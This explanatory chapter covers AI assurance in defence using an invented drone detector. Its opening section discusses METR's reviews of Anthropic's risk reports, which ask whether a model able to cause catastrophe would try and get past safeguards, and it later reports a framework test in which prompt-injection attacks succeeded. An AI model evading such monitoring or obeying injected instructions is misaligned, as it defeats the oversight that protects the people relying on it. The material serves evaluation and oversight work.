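In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

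There is no contradiction in this. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is able to cause it, that would try to, and that gets past the safeguards:

risk = (chance the model is able) × (chance it would try and succeed, if able)

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause the catastrophe. The risk is then at most 1 per cent, even if nobody knows anything about the model's aims or the safeguards. If a later model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the chance that it would do so if able must be 2 per cent or less to keep the risk within 1 per cent. Weak evidence about alignment therefore matters little for the first model, but the case for the second would depend on the evidence about alignment.

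A reader who saw only that METR agreed might therefore trust the safeguards more than METR does, and extend that trust to a stronger model.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows the same pattern more clearly. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote in its May summary that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research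 in any key field.

A reviewer in this position should record separate verdicts on the claim and the argument. They should note on the original trace link that its evidence is inadequate, and add a new link for their own evidence. Otherwise the next reader will see an accepted claim linked to a flawed survey and conclude that the survey was good enough. The ambulance aid's notice may work perfectly with detector 4.2, but the team cannot learn that from TR-52.

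### What outside assessors can see

Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, but the right still matters because an assessor who knows about it may choose words more carefully.

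The terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its veto and can now require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

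Greater access gave METR more to assess in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that another assessor might plausibly have interpreted much of the redacted evidence differently. METR had the same high level of access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

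### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this is far from enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors generally could not audit someone they had lived with or dated. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

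METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. But outsiders can see only the faults METR reported, not any it overlooked or described more gently out of friendship. Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement is a bigger problem, because it makes a promise to be strict hard to keep.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well catch errors in a long document, but Claude belongs to the model family being assessed, so it is far from an independent reviewer.

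The Ministry of Defence could reduce such conflicts by choosing and paying the aid's assessor itself, instead of leaving that to the developers. It could also forbid the assessor from selling the developers advice on how to pass, and ask the assessor to disclose friendships and former jobs as well as shares.

### Evidence from suppliers

A buyer often depends on evidence that a supplier would prefer to keep private. The British defence minister Luke Pollard said, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), that AI from outside the ministry must meet the same standards and provide the same level of assurance as AI developed within it. However, CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the directive's demands for monitoring and continuing assurance do not yet translate into concrete contract terms. A supplier can refuse to hand over test records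 that its contract doesn't mention, regardless of ministry policy.

People in industry and research discussed this problem in the workshops of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports the project's proposal that the supplier of a component, the manufacturer of the whole machine and the machine's operator build one assurance case together. To protect its secrets, a supplier could present its part as a closed module, so that the others would see the module's claims but not the argument inside.

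A team that uses a closed module should compare its definitions with the supplier's. Suppose the firm that supplies the aid's detector claims that it misses at most 5 per cent of protected vehicles "in daylight". The firm means any time when the sun is above the horizon, but it tested mostly around noon. The aid's team means any time up to an hour before sunset. Neither is lying, but the module's evidence may not cover late afternoon. The team can discover this only if the supplier reveals when it took its test images, so the contract should require at least a table of test conditions, even if the images stay secret.

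### When two auditors disagree

Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case. The ExamAI participants doubted that objective criteria for ensuring this would be easy to find, and noted several competing guidelines for structuring a case.

Auditors can disagree even about simple evidence. In the aid's invented test on vehicles with a red crescent, the upper bound was 3.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is within the 5 per cent limit. At 99 per cent confidence the upper bound is about 5.4 per cent, so an auditor who wants that level would reject a result that another auditor accepts. Neither would be mistaken, which is why the requirement has to fix the confidence level in advance, as the aid's trace record does.

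*Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines AI in public services and finds that British and EU requirements call for testing and oversight but let providers and public bodies make important decisions about measures and thresholds. The study also had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. It compared the results with human coders' labels, across eight configurations, and across five repeats with the same setup. These comparisons measure different properties, so an auditor who checks only agreement with the human labels could pass a system that another auditor would question after running it five times.

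A buyer can measure how much auditors disagree by giving two of them the same branch of an assurance case to assess independently. If one accepts the ambulance aid's notice and the other rejects it, the buyer should find out whether they disagreed about the facts, the threshold or how much doubt is tolerable. More evidence can settle a dispute about facts. The officer who accepts the risk should decide how much doubt to tolerate, and no auditor should make that decision without saying so.

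### Too few people who can do the work

The ExamAI participants concluded that auditing an AI safety function takes a high level of expertise in both safety assurance and data science. Few people have both. A safety engineer may accept 3,000 video frames as 3,000 independent tests, and a data scientist may never ask what happens after the detector misses a vehicle. Two reviewers can cover both fields between them, but only if they read the whole branch together, because errors often occur in the step from the statistics to the hazard.

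*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a January 2026 study by CETaS and CSEP, lists a lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure among the obstacles. This limits what outside firms can achieve, since a ministry without experts will struggle to tell a good assessor from a bad one. The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance also lists a lack of skills and limited access to information as barriers, and plans to work towards professional certification for assessors. Certification would help buyers exclude unqualified assessors, but it would not give qualified ones access to a supplier's records.

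### Applying the British directive

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow systematically reviewed the requirements of the Ministry of Defence's directive to find the practical obstacles to following it. They grouped these obstacles into eight areas. The areas include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They conclude that the directive provides a foundation for governance, but that the ministry needs better methods, more guidance and stronger organisations to put it into practice.

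The flawed branch has two of these difficulties. TR-52 shows how easily a result from an old version can go unnoticed. The notice works only if analysts respond to it, and a software test cannot show that they will.

Cockburn and Farrow studied the text of the directive, so their findings are stronger evidence of where its wording gives teams no help than of how often real projects fail. The Ministry of Defence anticipated some of these gaps in its cover note, which calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Until those tools exist, when a project falls short, a reviewer should record whether the team failed to do something possible or nobody yet knows how to do it. More work can fix the first problem, but the second may be a reason to restrict how the armed forces use the system.

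## Keeping the links valid after a system changes

In the flawed branch about the dusk notice, the test report was accurate, but it described detector 4.1 and the drone would carry detector 4.2. Changes like this happen throughout a system's life. Repeating every test after each change would take so much work that many teams would repeat none. Teams can use change impact analysis to find out which evidence a change affects and which they can keep.

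### Following a change through the links

The analysis starts from the change and works outwards:

1. Describe what changed, including anything outside the software, such as the place where people use it.
2. Follow the trace links from the changed item to every requirement, assumption and piece of evidence that depends on it.
3. Mark that evidence as out of date until someone has examined it.
4. Repeat the test, replace it with other evidence, or write down why the old result still holds.
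5. Follow the links upwards to the claims that relied on the evidence, and tell the people who accepted those claims.

Out-of-date evidence can still be accurate. Test report TR-31 remains an accurate record of how detector 4.2 performed on 120 vehicles, and the team should keep it in case they have to go back to that version or investigate an accident.

Keeping an old result needs a reason that somebody else could check. "The altitude warning reads only the altimeter, which has no connection to the camera" is a good reason because a reviewer can check it against the wiring and the code, while "We expect no change in behaviour" is too weak.

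The analysis finds only recorded dependencies. For example, hot weather can slow a computer down, but if the record of the aid's timing test doesn't mention temperature, the analysis will miss that test when the aid is used in a hotter region. The team should therefore also ask engineers and operators what else a change could affect, and add any missing links.

### Three changes to the ambulance aid

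The table covers three possible changes separately: the armed forces fit a sharper camera, the developers retrain the detector on more images of red crescents, or the drone moves to a hot, mountainous region. All of the details are invented.

| Evidence | New camera | Retrained detector | New region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's miss rate for each emblem and height band | Repeat, because the detector receives different pixels | Repeat, because any of the learned numbers may have changed | Add a test on local vehicles |
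| Time to process an image | Repeat, because larger images take longer | Survives if the new model does the same amount of calculation | Repeat in the heat |
| Test of the altitude warning's code | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Check that the altimeter gives height above the ground | Survives | Survives | Repeat over the local mountains |
| Proof that every exported image carries the warning line | Survives if the proof covers the new image size | Survives | Survives |
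| Trial of how often analysts catch the detector's misses | Repeat | Repeat, because the new version may miss different vehicles | Repeat, because analysts may not know the local vehicles |
| Test of whether planners know what a missing box means | Survives | Survives | Survives for the same planners |

The officer who accepted the aid's misses also has to look at the new results in all three cases.

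The new region is the easiest change to overlook because the software and its version number stay the same. A team that reviews its evidence only after a new release would miss it. Tests of the altitude warning's code would not reveal a problem in the mountains either, so the team needs the link to the assumption about the altimeter to know that it must check that assumption again.

If the developers retrained the detector because of its failures on verification set V3, the final test needs new images.

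When several parts of a system change at once, one test of the complete new system can show whether it meets the requirement, but if the system fails, the test won't show which change was responsible. Running the old and new detectors on the same recordings from the new camera would separate the effect of retraining from the effects of the other changes.

### Do trace links help people who change software?

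Trace links take work to create and keep up to date, but they can help developers maintain software. *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) reports a controlled experiment in which 71 participants worked on real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend less on programming skill. With the links, they were on average 24 per cent faster and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions.

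These are large effects, but the experiment concerned conventional software, where a link can lead from a requirement to the code a developer needs to change. The detector has no specific code for red crescents that a link could lead to. Deciding whether an old test report still supports a claim is also a different task from working out how to change a program. And the time saved on each task doesn't account for the work of making the links. The experiment is therefore good evidence for linking the altitude warning's code, but only indirect evidence for linking the rest of the aid's assurance case.

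### Regression tests and changed hardware

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. When a project updates its AI, for example by training it on new data, the Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviours. It wants assurance that the update had its intended effect without causing problems such as "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while learning another.

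A total can hide this kind of loss. In an invented example, detectors 4.2 and 4.3 each miss 10 of the same 1,000 test vehicles. Comparing the results vehicle by vehicle might show that 4.3 finds eight vehicles that 4.2 missed but misses eight that 4.2 found, and that the newly missed vehicles all have a red cross and were seen from high up. If the test contained only 100 such vehicles, 4.3 misses at least 8 per cent of them, which exceeds the 5 per cent limit for each group.

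The ministry also requires the project to demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new processor or operating system. A team that tests the AI on one system and uses it on another must analyse, understand and mitigate the differences. If people intend to modify the AI in service, processes must already be in place to keep its behaviour acceptable and manage any change in risk.

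Even if nobody changes anything, the project must also monitor the operational environment to make sure the system stays within its ODD, and monitor the AI's performance against the operational requirements. The directive specifies only an "appropriate" rate of monitoring in both cases and leaves the project to decide what that is. When the AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should also check its output.

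### Monitoring when nobody knows the right answer

A rain forecast can be checked the next day, but the aid's output may never be checked against what was really there, because nobody reports an ambulance that both the detector and the analyst overlooked.

The team can monitor several indirect signs in real time. The drone's records show its height, the time of day and the brightness of the images, which reveal most departures from the ODD. The team can also record how many boxes the detector draws, its confidence scores, which boxes analysts add or delete, and how long they spend on each image. These signs are ambiguous. If the number of boxes halves in a week, the ambulances may have left the area or the detector may have stopped recognising them. If analysts stop adding boxes, the detector may have improved or the analysts may have stopped looking. Planted errors can help the team tell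 which of these has happened.

To make a direct estimate, the team has to find out the right answers later. Each month, expert reviewers could spend more time on a random sample of images and use later flights and reports from the ground to establish what was in them. The sample has to include images without boxes, because reviewing only the boxes can reveal false alarms but not missed vehicles.

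As an invented example, suppose that the monthly sample contains 200 protected vehicles and that the team stops using the aid if the detector misses six or more of them. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would trigger the rule by chance in about one month in 60. If the miss rate rose to 5 per cent, the chance of triggering the rule in the first month would be 94 per cent. But a rise to 3 per cent would not trigger the rule in 44 per cent of months, so the team should also add up the results over longer periods. These figures assume that the vehicles are independent and that the reviewers find all the protected vehicles in the sample.

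Before the aid enters service, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running, the team should decide what action each result will lead to. The rules below are invented examples.

| What monitoring finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Snow appears in part of the region | Restrict the aid to flights elsewhere |
| Analysts catch less than 90% of planted errors | Have a second analyst check every image |
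| No monitoring data arrives for a week | Restrict use to low-risk flights until it does |
| The detector missed six or more of the 200 vehicles in the sample | Stop use until the team finds and corrects the cause |
| Nobody can establish which version of the detector is running | Stop use, because no test report can be matched to it |

Missing data needs its own rule because an enemy may jam the drone's radio link. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out that monitoring cannot keep an assurance argument current if the data never reaches the monitor. They recommend that a system switch to a predetermined, cautious fallback when it loses contact with its operator, and return control as soon as contact is restored.

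Stopping use of the aid has risks too. In an earlier invented test, analysts working without boxes overlooked 10 per cent of protected vehicles, so an aid that has become slightly worse may still be better than none. Whoever sets the stopping rule should know how well the analysts do without the aid.

### Updating an assurance case without starting again

A manufacturer might sell the aid with or without a thermal camera, and with a choice of detectors. Engineers call a family of related products like this a software product line. Ten optional features allow up to 1,024 products, too many for each to have its own assurance case. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, propose a single case for the whole family, with labels showing which products each part applies to.

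After a change, the method gives each part of the assurance case one of three marks. "Reuse" means the part still holds, "revise" means it doesn't, and "recheck" means the analysis is inconclusive. The first pass works down from the main claim and checks whether each argument is still sound. The second works up from the evidence and gives each claim the worst mark among its argument and its supporting claims.

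If the aid's height limit rose from 400 to 600 metres, the argument that divides the detector's misses by emblem and height band would get "revise", because it would lack three claims, one for each emblem in the new band. The team would know to test those claims next. The results for the lower bands could still get "reuse".

The automatic analysis works on arguments that engineers built from formal templates. It marks handwritten arguments, and everything below them, as "recheck", so most of the aid's case would get that mark. Murphy and colleagues also assume that a claim that doesn't refer to a model of the system never goes out of date. If the team entered "the test vehicles resemble those in the region" as such a claim, it would keep its "reuse" mark even after the drone moved to another continent. To avoid this, the team would have to model the region too.

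Sofia and colleagues address the same problem in defence, where armed forces buy hardware over decades but may need to change its software within days. They want certifiers to re-examine only the arguments that a change affects. One tool they describe, the Evidential Tool Bus, is a framework for continuous software certification. It generates an updated, time-stamped assurance record whenever someone patches a system, so the certifying authority can see what changed and why. For the aid, such a record could have shown that the newest report on the dusk notice was older than the detector on the drone.

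Sofia and colleagues report that the tool has so far had only civilian validation. Their research institute, fortiss, also presents the tool as one of its own results. They propose demonstrating the full process between 2027 and 2029 with an authority that can certify systems. Even then, a time stamp can prove only when a record was made, so a team could still promptly record an unsuitable test after every patch.

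### Can a total score hide a failed requirement?

A third approach is to repeat the tests often enough to keep the evidence current. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) describes a framework in which tests of a system's safeguards run on a schedule or after an event such as an update. Each test produces a success rate. At each level, the framework calculates a weighted sum of the rates and compares it with a threshold, until it reaches a single claim, which it rates red, amber or green.

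Their worked example is a fictitious firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work.

| | Data protection | Resistance to misuse | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 60% | 40% | — |
| Score | 85% | 77% | 81.8% |
| Threshold | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The system failed on resistance to misuse, largely because 3 of 10 attempts at prompt injection succeeded. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The system still received an overall rating of "Green with Exceptions".

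The total could meet the threshold despite a much worse failure. The prompt injection test carries half the weight of its branch, and so a fifth of the total. If all ten attacks had succeeded and every other test had scored 100 per cent, the system would have scored exactly 80 per cent, which is enough to pass.

The ambulance aid could pass in the same way. Suppose it finds 99.5 per cent of vehicles marked with a red cross but 25 per cent of those with a red crescent, processes 99.4 per cent of images in time, and passes every test of the altitude warning and the export line. With equal weights, these five invented results average 84.8 per cent.

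Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that adding up scores can dilute a failure, so they check every level separately and attach a record of each failure to the final rating. This works for readers who open the list of exceptions, but an officer responsible for 30 systems may look only at the colours. A critical requirement should therefore be an unweighted condition the system must meet, so that failing it makes the whole rating red. Murphy and colleagues' rule of passing the worst mark upwards has this effect. Lupo and colleagues applied a similar rule when they compared their framework with 13 others, by not letting strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

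### Models that a supplier updates remotely

The general-purpose model that writes summaries for the planners may run on its supplier's computers. The supplier could replace it overnight under the same product name, and the project's test reports would then describe a model the project no longer uses. Requiring the supplier to get the project's agreement to any new version helps, but the project also needs a way to find out about a change and time to respond.

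According to CSIS, the Ministry of Defence's standard contract terms on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not properly cover the assets that AI depends on. Its recommendations for AI contracts include:

- rights to training data, model weights (the learned numbers), evaluation data, operational data and configuration files
- copies of the training data, weights and configuration files in escrow, in case the supplier fails or refuses access
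- a minimum period of notice before the supplier withdraws the service or materially changes it
- disclosure, at the start and after any material change, of the outside models and components in the system and the countries where it runs
- money set aside for monitoring, retraining and updates throughout the system's life
- agreed conditions that trigger a decision about retraining, and a named person to make it

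CSIS also recommends a faster approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operational domain. Material changes, such as a new model architecture or a new domain, would still need the full process. Some division like this seems unavoidable, because the European Defence Agency has found that military AI needs updates too often for full qualification each time. But even retraining in the same domain could cause a detector to lose its ability to recognise a red cross from high altitude. The faster route should therefore still include every regression test on critical requirements. It should save time on paperwork and on evidence that the change cannot affect.

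Notice of a change is useful only if the project can act on it, so the contract should let the project run the old and new versions side by side during the notice period and stay on the old one if the new one fails. Similarly, a copy of the weights in escrow helps a ministry only if it has the computers and staff to run the model.

The team can also watch for changes the supplier forgets to announce. For example, it could send the model the same 200 marked images every night and compare the summaries. A language model's wording often varies, so the team should first measure how much the results differ from night to night with a known version. A sudden jump in that difference would then be a reason to ask the supplier what happened.

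### Dated records and the strike on a school in Minab

Data can become dangerous just by getting old. On 28 February 2026, during the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media put the deaths at 168 children and 14 adults, though some other counts are lower. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* carries a CNN report citing two people briefed on the US military's preliminary findings. They said US forces hit the school by accident while attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard facility, using target coordinates created from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information.

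The school had once been part of the same compound as the facility, but satellite images from 2016 already showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The age of an image can therefore affect whether an attack meets a legal requirement.

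AI's role in the strike is disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes, so the headline goes further than the reporting. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, whose Maven system the US military used for targeting in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. An official quoted by KEYT described failures that went back years and involved several layers.

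Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Anyone citing the case should check for official findings since then, because press reports alone are not enough to establish how much the data, the software and the people each contributed to the strike.

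Dated records would help investigators tell whether the software had presented old information as current, or had shown how old the information was to someone who went ahead anyway. For each target, they would need the date of every image and report, the date someone last confirmed them, the software version, what the software displayed, and who decided to proceed.

Dates may not be enough to prevent such a strike. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, information about the intelligence's age was available, but people could ignore it. The ambulance aid's team could guard against this by having the software withhold its boxes when the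 evidence for the current detector or region has expired. Only a named officer could override the block, and the software would record the officer's reason and the time.
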